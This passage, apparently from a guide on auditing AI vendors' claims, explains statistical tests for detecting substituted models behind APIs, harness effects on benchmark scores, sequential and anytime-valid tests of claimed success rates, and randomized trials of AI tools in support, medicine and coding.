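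Suppose two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 24, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 18. Then MMD² is estimated as 20 + 24 − 2 × 18 = 8. If both sources were the same, the three averages would differ only by chance and the result would be close to zero. The tester can use a permutation test to find out how large a value chance could produce. This means pooling the answers to each prompt, dividing them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recalculating MMD², and repeating the process many times. The p-value is calculated as in the simple test of question order earlier. If 12 of 999 shuffles give 8 or more, p is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013.

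Gao and colleagues' test, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, had a median power of 77.4% for detecting models that had a hidden watermark or were quantized, meaning their weights were stored at lower precision. It detected nearly every swap between different models. The exceptions were pairs within the Llama family, such as the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which it told apart 75% of the time. Replacing the larger version with the smaller one would save a provider money and be hard for a customer to notice.

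In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models, for less than $1 per test. The test flagged 11. Its false-alarm rate is 1%, so chance can't explain that many, but the result doesn't show that the 11 services had swapped models, because quantization or different sampling settings could also have changed the answers. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B gave answers about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were, yet they looked like the answers of a similar model with less variety. A flag also doesn't mean that a service's answers are worse. On a coding test, distance from the reference was only moderately related to differences in accuracy. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test. The paper discloses this and says the researchers shared no results with any provider before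 publication.

### When only some answers come from a cheaper model

A dishonest provider can make detection much harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If only a share ρ of the answers comes from the substitute, the difference between the average answers is multiplied by ρ, and MMD² by ρ². With 20% substitution, the value of 8 in the example would fall to 0.04 × 8 = 0.32, and a tester would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of answers came from a quantized version, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

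Honest providers also use different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties, often without documenting them. A test that allows for all these settings will miss more substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method that tries to distinguish a change of settings from a change of model. It measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, then finds the temperature at which the answers as a whole look normal. A change of settings tends to affect all the answers, so this adjustment removes much of its effect. Individual answers from a substitute model still stand out, and the method counts those whose improbability is more than three standard deviations above the typical level for the claimed model. It flags the service if the count is higher than honest settings would usually give.

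On 26 apparently honest services, the method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. The researchers compared it with the MMD test and a rank-based test, both adapted to allow for the same range of settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced the rank-based test, which checks where each answer from the service would rank among many from the reference. Neither adapted test had any power to detect 10% substitution in the main comparisons. The comparison may favour the researchers' own method, since they chose how to adapt the others.

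*API-TAIL* also reports a serious weakness in the method. When an older Qwen model supplied 10% of the answers under ordinary user settings, the method detected the substitution 69% of the time if the older model came from one provider, but never if it came from the developer's own platform.

Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise questions from any fixed set of test prompts and send them to the genuine model, while serving everyone else a cheaper one. Hardware makers used a similar trick with benchmark apps, which testers got around by renaming the app so that the device would not recognise it. Testers can make AI benchmarks harder to recognise by using prompts that look like a customer's ordinary work.

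### Closed models, updates and routing

All of these tests need a trusted reference, which is hard to get for a closed model such as GPT or Claude. A reseller's customer can use the developer's official service as the reference. *KBF* (2026) reports a method of this kind, based on what a model does and doesn't know, that detected all 155 substitutions tried across 16 services and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. Sixteen comparisons are too few to rule out a substantial false-alarm rate, since a method with a rate of 17% would still have a 5% chance of raising none. Such checks seem to be needed, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

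If the developer itself changes the model, the customer has no independent copy to compare it with. The customer can instead compare new answers with saved ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest. Repeating the test this way will show whether the service has changed, but not whether the cause was an improvement, a cost-saving measure or a new system prompt. To find out whether the change matters, the customer has to rerun a set of tasks and compare success rates.

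Some products openly route requests to different models depending on difficulty or demand. A two-sample test would flag such a service even if it worked as advertised. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) therefore proposes estimating the share of requests that go to another model, in addition to testing for a difference. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD test to the tools an agent chooses instead of the text it writes.

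### The same model in a different harness

A buyer can receive the same model that the vendor tested and still get very different results, even if nobody cheats and the harness contains no answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an extreme example. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games, and its score depends partly on how few actions a model needs. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses two of OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

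| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score, cost | Provider Adapter: score, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results from each harness. At the same high effort setting, the gap between the two harnesses was 45 points. The model scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort.

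The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that OpenAI tested an assembled system but sells a model. The objection is only partly fair, because any developer can turn on the two features used in the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex already use them, so the higher score may be more relevant to customers of those products. The Next Web's objection to comparing Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is stronger, though it admits it published that comparison itself. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. On the public games, the two features alone raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

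Time limits can produce a similar gap. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Codex and in Terminus-2, a basic harness that works with any model. Codex scored about 20 points higher with GPT-5.4 and about 30 points higher with GPT-5.4 mini. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long for each task, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Codex had mostly made the models faster, which matters more to a programmer waiting for an answer than to a company running jobs overnight.

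Harness effects are sometimes smaller. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed 13% of the results, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between harnesses in 8 of 12 comparisons. But OpenCode, one of the three harnesses, trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another model. A vendor therefore can't assume that a gain measured with one model will carry over to the next.

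### What the buyer needs to know

For a score to inform a purchase, the vendor would have to disclose:

- the exact model version, whether customers can buy it, and any quantization or routing to other models
- the harness and its version, including tools, memory features and reasoning effort
- the limits on time and tokens, and what the run cost
- the version of the benchmark, since repairs to Terminal-Bench alone changed some scores by up to 12 points
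- the same details for every rival in the comparison.

ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both harnesses, so a buyer can use those from the harness closer to its own setup. If neither is close, the vendor's score is weak evidence of how the system will perform for the buyer, who should run a trial with the harness and time limits it intends to use.

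## How can results from real use test a claimed success rate?

A buyer that runs its own trial can test the vendor's claim directly on real cases. Suppose a vendor says its support agent resolves 90% of customer requests. The buyer draws a random sample of requests, applies a definition of "resolved" that both sides accept, and counts the successes. A biased sample or a disputed definition would make all the tests below unreliable.

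### A fixed number of cases

The null hypothesis is that the agent's true success rate is at least 90%. Suppose it resolves 168 of 200 requests, or 84%. The exact one-sided p-value is the probability of 32 or more failures if the true rate is exactly 90%:

p = Σ C(200, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(200 − k), summed from k = 32 to 200

This probability is about 0.005, so the buyer can reject the claim at the 5% level. Any result of 172 successes or fewer would have been enough to reject it. The 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is 78% to 88%, so the buyer can estimate the size of the shortfall.

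For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of cases a buyer needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q)))/(0.9 − q)]²

where q is the true rate. If q is 85%, n is about 250. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time needs only about 70 cases, but one at 88% needs nearly 1,500. Small exaggerations are therefore expensive to detect if people have to grade every case.

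### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

The fixed test assumes that the buyer chose 200 cases in advance and looked at the p-value once. Results from real use arrive one at a time, and a buyer who sees a run of failures will want to know right away whether to cancel the contract.

If the buyer recalculates the p-value as the cases come in, each recalculation is another opportunity for it to fall below 0.05 by chance. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes how McPherson calculated this effect for medical trials. In one scenario, checking the accumulating data ten times without adjustment raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%. A stricter threshold of 1.07% at each check brought the overall rate back to 5%, but the researchers had to plan the number and timing of the checks beforehand.

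Someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value, with no limit on the number of checks, is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, 2026). Testing each new production batch separately doesn't help either, because every check carries the full risk of a false alarm (*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026). With 52 independent weekly checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

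*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this mistake back to 1940, when the mathematician William Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception. The paper also cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant. Ramdas and colleagues think that disapproval has not stopped the practice and that researchers need tests that stay valid when they check results during data collection.

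### A test the buyer can check after every case

One such test treats the claim as a set of betting odds. The buyer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the vendor on every case. To do this, the buyer chooses a suspected success rate, here 80%, and multiplies the stake by the probability of the result at the suspected rate divided by its probability at the claimed rate:

- After a failure, multiply by 0.20/0.10 = 2.
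- After a success, multiply by 0.80/0.90 = 8/9.

The buyer rejects the claim if the stake ever reaches 20. Five failures in a row would do it, since 2⁵ = 32.

If the claim is exactly true, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1

so the expected value of the stake stays at 1 no matter how many cases the buyer checks. If the agent is better than claimed, the buyer loses money on average. At a true rate of 95%, for example, the average multiplier is 0.94.

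Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a limit on false alarms:

P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the claim is true. This is because the expected final stake is at most 1, even if the buyer stops betting once the stake reaches 20. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 1 in 20, those cases alone would bring the expected value above 1.

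The limit holds for as long as the test runs, so the buyer can check after every case, stop for any reason, or add more cases later. If the stake reaches 20 and then falls, the rejection still stands. One divided by the highest stake so far is a p-value that remains valid whenever the buyer checks it.

A false claim tends to make the stake grow. If the true success rate is 80%, its logarithm increases on average by

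0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(8/9) ≈ 0.0444

per case. Reaching 20 requires an increase of ln 20 ≈ 3.00, so the typical wait is 3.00/0.0444, or about 67 cases. The true average is a little higher, because the last failure usually carries the stake past 20. Individual waits also vary a great deal, with a standard deviation of roughly 60 cases.

The guarantee depends on each case having at least a 90% chance of success, whatever happened earlier. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time over a year could break this condition if its failures clustered, such as during outages. After a few failures, the chance of another would be above 10%, and the stake could reach 20 more often than the guarantee allows. To test the year's average, the buyer should take cases from the year's records in random order.

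### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed a closely related method in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. It multiplies the same ratios but can also stop by accepting the vendor's claim. Suppose the tester allows a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim and a 10% chance of accepting the claim when the true rate is 80%. The tester then rejects the claim when the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105. Twenty successes in a row would be enough to accept it.

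Wald's test needs about 54 cases on average, whether the true success rate is 80% or 90%. A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 100, and no test with those error rates needs fewer cases on average than Wald's at either success rate. But Ramdas and colleagues note that Wald's stopping rule has to be fixed beforehand. The betting test lets the buyer stop or continue for any reason, but it never accepts a claim. A stake of 0.1 only means that the buyer hasn't found evidence against the vendor.

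*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's test to check whether a change to an agent has made it worse. In a worked example with the rates above, the paper reports that the test would need 34 trials on average to detect the drop to 80%, but its own formula gives about 54.

Bhardwaj's experiments used agents for online shopping, customer support and programming. Wald's test stopped after 22 trials, compared with 100 for a fixed test, and cut the average cost of a check from $0.287 to $0.064. Because the agents passed every trial, these figures show how quickly the test approves a perfect agent but not how quickly it catches a bad one. The paper reports a power of zero for both pass/fail tests because there was no drop in the success rate to detect.

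*AgentAssay* also compares "fingerprints", numerical summaries of how an agent worked, such as the number of steps it took and the tools it used. Using fingerprints raised the reported power to 86%. Since success rates stayed at 100%, the fingerprints detected changes in behaviour that did not affect success. That could be useful as an early warning, but a buyer who wants to know if the agent still succeeds 90% of the time would count such detections as false alarms. The most ambitious version of the system used stored transcripts instead of new trials. Bhardwaj acknowledges that these generally can't show whether a new version of the agent has become worse, since that version has to be run first.

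### Betting on several rates at once

The betting test works best when the suspected rate is close to the true one. Here is what the buyer's stake would be after the earlier result of 168 successes and 32 failures, depending on the suspected rate:

| Suspected rate | Multiplier for a failure | Multiplier for a success | Final stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.5 | 0.833 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 0.889 | 10.95 |
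| 85% | 1.5 | 0.944 | 29.14 |
| 88% | 1.2 | 0.978 | 7.84 |

The fixed test gave a p-value of 0.005 for the same data, but a buyer who bet on 80% would have rejected the claim only if the stake had reached 20 at some earlier point. The betting test needs more evidence partly because it lets the buyer look at any time, and partly because 80% was a poor guess. If the true rate is 85%, a bet on 80% typically takes nearly 800 cases to reach 20, while a bet on 85% takes about 245.

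The buyer can hedge by splitting the stake between several rates before seeing any results. Putting half on 80% and half on 85% would have produced (10.95 + 29.14)/2 = 20.05, just above the 20 needed to reject the claim. Splitting adds little delay, because either half can reject the claim alone by growing 40-fold, compared with 20-fold for an unsplit stake. At a true rate of 80%, the typical wait rises from about 67 cases to at most 83.

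Such a mixture is an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a null hypothesis that stays valid however often someone checks it. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of an e-process is at most 1 no matter when the tester stops. The value of the e-process at a given stopping point is called an e-value. Ville's inequality applies to every e-process.

The buyer can also estimate the suspected rate from the earlier cases and update it as results arrive. However, using the raw success rate as the estimate can wipe out the stake. If the first request failed, the estimate would be 0%, and a success on the next request would multiply the stake by 0/0.9 = 0, leaving it at zero for the rest of the test. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and recommend smoothing the estimates to avoid it.

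The best bet also depends on how many cases the buyer can check. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) concerns trials that compare a single treatment's success rate with a fixed standard, which is the same statistical problem. It describes research showing that, when the maximum number of cases is fixed, a tester should bet more aggressively than usual when behind and less aggressively when ahead.

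E-processes can also give an interval for the true success rate, as well as test a claimed one. The tester runs a separate bet against every possible rate and keeps the rates whose bets have never reached 20. There is at least a 95% chance that the resulting interval contains the true rate throughout the test. *CELEUS* (2026) uses this approach to estimate a language model's score on a large pool of questions by grading only some of them. For each candidate score, it runs one bet that the true score is higher and another that it is lower, and the evaluator can stop grading when the interval is narrow enough.

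### Detecting a later decline

A claim may be true when the buyer signs the contract and false six months later. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that sends 93% of support tickets to the right department on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after an unannounced model update.

The betting test would be slow to detect such a decline, because the stake shrinks while the agent does well. After 1,000 cases at a true success rate of 90%, a bet on 80% that started at 1 would typically be worth about e^(−37). If the success rate then fell to 80%, the bet would need more than 800 further cases to get back to 1.

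To avoid this, a method called CUSUM never lets a long good period count against the buyer. Before each case, it raises the stake to 1 if it has fallen below that. With L as the multiplier for the latest case (2 or 8/9 here), the new value is

M_new = L × max(M_old, 1)

The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds a fresh stake of 1 before every case, which amounts to betting on all possible starting dates for the decline:

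M_new = L × (M_old + 1)

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both start with M = 0. After ten successes followed by three failures, the ordinary bet is worth 2.5, while M is 8 under CUSUM and 58 under Shiryaev–Roberts.

Because these methods keep adding money, Ville's inequality no longer applies. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) instead prove in *E-detectors* that if the buyer raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α cases. With a threshold of 1,000 and 50 requests a day, that average is at least 20 days. False alarms will happen eventually, so a buyer should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a breach of contract.

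At that threshold, CUSUM would typically take about 156 cases to detect a fall to 80% and about 59 to detect a fall to 71%. Shiryaev–Roberts is never slower at the same threshold, and Shin and colleagues recommend it when the tester has too little past data to work out a lower threshold for CUSUM.

The researchers demonstrated the method on basketball, monitoring the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning and losing margins from 2010 to 2018 for an improvement, with a threshold of 1,000. The method detected one during the 2014–15 season, soon after LeBron James returned to the team. The example is useful because the margins didn't follow any convenient statistical formula. The researchers only had to assume that no margin would exceed 80 points.

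### Monitoring in hospitals

Monitoring of this kind is still rare, even where mistakes can injure people. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. According to the paper, clinicians often check performance by hand and only occasionally, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline.

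They propose two tests. The first checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount since before the tool's release. The second checks whether performance is below a stated minimum, which is how to test a claim that an agent succeeds 90% of the time. The tests can give different results. For example, a tool that scored 96% before release and scores 91% now has lost five percentage points but still meets a 90% minimum.

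The paper is a proposal and doesn't report a trial. It covers only predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk, not language models. Its most serious practical problem, which applies to both, is that the tests depend on knowing whether each prediction was right, and in medicine that information may be late, costly or missing. Hospitals sometimes use a substitute, such as readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90, but Dolin and colleagues warn that substitutes can be inaccurate and may become less accurate over time.

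### Combining automatic grades with human ones

A buyer of a support agent can get cheap grades by having a language model judge every conversation. The judge will make mistakes, so the buyer also has people grade a random sample. Prediction-powered inference uses the human grades to correct the automatic ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

corrected rate = automatic success rate on n cases − average (automatic grade − human grade) on m cases

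Suppose the judge passes 91% of 10,000 conversations. On a separate random sample of 300, it passes 273, while people pass 261 of the same conversations. The judge's pass rate is therefore too high by 12/300, or 4 percentage points, and the corrected rate for the 10,000 is 87%.

The standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m)

where p is the automatic success rate, b is the judge's average error and d is the share of cases on which the judge and the people disagree. If the judge wrongly passed 15 of the 300 and wrongly failed 3, then d is 0.06, and the standard error is √(0.91 × 0.09/10,000 + (0.06 − 0.04²)/300) ≈ 0.014.

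| Grades used | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic only | 91% | 90.4% to 91.6% |
| Human only | 87% | 83.2% to 90.8% |
| Combined | 87% | 84.2% to 89.8% |

The automatic grades alone seem to confirm the vendor's 90%. The human grades alone are inconclusive, while the combined estimate puts the true rate just below the claim. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* measures the benefit of combining them as an effective sample size, the number of human grades that would give an equally narrow interval on their own. Here it is about 560, so adding the automatic grades to the 300 human ones narrowed the interval as much as about 260 more human grades would have.

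Unlike the earlier correction for reviewers of transcripts, this method doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, but it does require the human-graded cases to be representative. If people graded only the conversations that customers complained about, the correction would be wrong for the rest. The method also doesn't help if the judge often disagrees with people. In this example, the simple formula would do worse than the human grades alone if the judge and the human graders disagreed on more than about 11% of cases.

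These intervals are valid for a sample size chosen in advance. A buyer who recalculates them every week faces the same problem as with p-values. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* describes research that addresses this by using the corrected estimate from each batch in a test designed for continuous checking.

### Weak spots behind a good average

An agent can meet its claimed rate overall and still fail often on one kind of request. Zhou and colleagues studied a language-model system that extracts social information from clinical notes, such as whether a patient has stable housing. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories.

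They wanted to know whether an auditor could find such weak spots without having people check every item. Their null hypothesis was that the system succeeds at least 83% of the time in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. The auditor looks for groups where the system might do worse, draws cases from them, and bets against the system as in the test above. If the null hypothesis is true, each bet has an expected multiplier of at most 1, so the auditor can follow hunches and change targets without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

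On the clinical notes, an automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weakest categories without being given each item's category. The most successful version of the test estimated the failure rate from earlier results and accounted for the time the auditor needed to find a weak spot. In a separate simulation, an auditor given the weak spot from the start typically needed only 15 to 25 cases.

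The same freedom to choose requests would invalidate a test of the overall rate. A buyer who picks difficult requests and finds a success rate of 75% has not refuted a claim of 90% for requests in general.

Passing an audit of this kind is also weaker evidence than failing one. Zhou and colleagues found that auditors with a fixed plan often passed systems that had a weakness, because they rarely looked in the right place. A certificate from such an audit is worth little unless the auditor can show that the same method finds known weaknesses.

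### Does the system know when it is likely to fail?

Some systems give a confidence figure with each answer. A system is calibrated if these figures match its results, so that about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct. These figures are performance claims too, and a buyer may rely on them to decide which answers a person should check.

The buyer can test calibration by betting against each stated figure. Suppose the buyer suspects that the system succeeds 85% of the time when it states 95%, and 50% of the time when it states 60%. A failure at 95% then multiplies the stake by 0.15/0.05 = 3, while a failure at 60% multiplies it by 0.50/0.40 = 1.25. If the system is calibrated, the average multiplier is 1 at both confidence levels, so the buyer can combine all the cases in one running test.

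*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) develops more general tests of this type and applies them to weather forecasts. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) recommends plotting the evidence over time. A rising line indicates a period of poor calibration, but a falling line could mean either that the forecasts improved or that they became wrong in a different way.

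Delayed outcomes make the test harder. Suppose a support agent predicts every day whether that day's requests will stay resolved for a week. It makes several more predictions before the first outcome is known, so the outcome periods overlap. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that multiplying the results together then no longer gives a valid running test. It describes a corrected process that is valid but much less likely to detect poor calibration. The 2023 paper instead raises the threshold for rejection from 1/α to e × ln(k)/α, where k is the delay in forecasting periods and e ≈ 2.718. For daily forecasts with a seven-day delay, the threshold at the 5% level rises from 20 to about 106.

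Calibration alone doesn't make confidence figures useful. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its figures can't help anyone find the failures. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) compares two sets of forecasts using scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities, and constructs e-values for the difference in scores. A buyer could use this method to check whether one agent's confidence figures are more informative than another's.

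### Stopping a run that is going wrong

Sequential tests can also stop an agent partway through a run, before it wastes more time or money. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with a verifier, a model that scores an agent's work after every step. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed. The method divides the likelihood of the scores so far in a failing run by their likelihood in a successful one, and stops the run if the ratio gets too high.

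Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so the researchers estimated the ratio from a few hundred runs with known results. Ville's threshold of 1/α isn't reliable when the ratio is estimated, and a version based on it slightly exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate in one of their tests. So they set the threshold by checking how high the ratio rose in runs that had succeeded.

On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, they allowed the methods to stop up to 40% of successful runs by mistake:

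| Method | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw scores | 84% | 60% |
| Raw scores with a corrected threshold | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, but the agent's accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The other methods in the comparison needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy.

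E-valuator tests individual runs, so it can't confirm or refute a vendor's overall success rate. It would also stop many of a reliable agent's successful runs. If the HotpotQA rates applied to an agent that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs, E-valuator would stop 78 of the 100 failing runs and 279 of the successful ones. Only 22% of the stopped runs would have failed, and the agent's success rate would drop from 90% to about 62% unless someone restarted the stopped runs.

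## When do live results count as evidence?

The tests in the last section are only as reliable as the live results they use. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, Reiter sees no alternative to measuring how AI systems affect real users, and notes that such experiments are very rare. But live results are easy to inflate, often unintentionally.

### Who picks the cases, and what counts as success?

Suppose a company receives 1,000 support requests. Its agent passes 300 of the harder ones to human staff, attempts the other 700 and resolves 630. The vendor can truthfully report a 90% success rate, although the agent resolved only 63% of all requests. Collecting more data in the same way would make the 90% estimate more precise, but it would still leave out the requests passed to staff.

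Customers also tend to give an AI system tasks they expect it to do well. In introducing a survey on AI use, METR (2026) says that data from wide deployment is very large in volume and fairly cheap, but typically subject to selection effects.

The definition of success can matter just as much. If the agent closes 900 of 1,000 tickets and 150 of those customers write again about the same problem within a week, it has closed 90% of the tickets but solved at most 75% of the problems. Some of the customers who didn't write again may have given up.

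Measures of programming output have a similar weakness. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites field studies in which AI tools raised output by 14% to 51%. Those studies counted lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests (changes submitted for review). All three can rise without more work getting done, because a developer with an AI tool may write longer code or split one change into several.

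Missing outcomes leave a range of possible success rates. If 400 of 1,000 customers answer a survey and 360 say the agent solved their problem, the rate among those who answered is 90%. The rate among all 1,000 could be as low as 36%, if the agent failed everyone who didn't answer, or as high as 96%. Surveying more customers won't narrow this range unless a larger share of them answer. It's better to follow up with a random sample of the 600 who didn't answer. If the company reaches everyone in that sample and 70% report success, the estimate for all customers is (360 + 0.7 × 600)/1,000 = 78%.

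Outcomes that take time to appear can also make a system look better than it is. If "resolved" means that the customer didn't complain within a week, customers who made requests yesterday have had only one day to complain. The buyer should count only requests that are at least a week old.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-generated patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, to find out how many patches that pass the benchmark's automated tests would be good enough for a real project. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

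The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with approved patches on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written, while others broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

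The 68% has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's intervals don't include. Even if the true figure were two standard errors lower, the gap would still be more than 15 points. The more important limitation is that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

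### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals had a similar experience with an older kind of AI, a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, sold the model and reported an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63. At the alert threshold tested, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, despite raising alerts in 18% of all stays. This doesn't show that Epic falsified its figures, since Epic may have tested the model on different patients or defined sepsis differently. Epic has since revised the model.

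Many of the correct alerts probably helped little. The model flagged about 840 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of those it flagged had not received timely antibiotics. In most of the other cases, doctors had acted promptly and might have done so without an alert.

### What would have happened without the system?

A success rate includes every good outcome, even those that would have happened anyway. Comparing results before and after a company adopts an AI system doesn't solve this problem, because the cases may have changed too. For example, Dolin and colleagues point out that the share of patients with flu changes with the season.

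Random assignment randomly decides which cases the system handles, so any other differences between the two groups, including ones nobody has measured, are due to chance. Suppose a company randomly sends 1,000 requests to its agent, which resolves 90% of them, and 1,000 to its existing service, which resolves 86%. The agent's estimated effect is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 6.8 points using the formula for separate samples. The vendor's claim of 90% may be accurate, but the buyer is paying for an improvement of about 4 points.

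*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read each scan. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both.

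The researchers had to wait to calculate these detection rates until they knew which cancers the radiologists had missed. They therefore also counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872. With the published rates, these sizes imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. The AI group had about 76 more detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might not have caused symptoms within two years, so the higher detection rate alone doesn't show how much the women benefited.

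### Two trials of AI coding tools

Becker and colleagues, at METR, used random assignment to test whether AI tools made programmers faster. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and chance decided whether they could use AI on each one. They defined the tasks before the assignment, so the AI could not change what counted as a task. The measure of the effect was

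S = (average time with AI allowed)/(average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%. A vendor that had only surveyed these developers could have sincerely advertised a speed-up that didn't exist. The result applies to early-2025 tools and developers working on large projects they already knew, so it doesn't show that AI slows down programmers in general.

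METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

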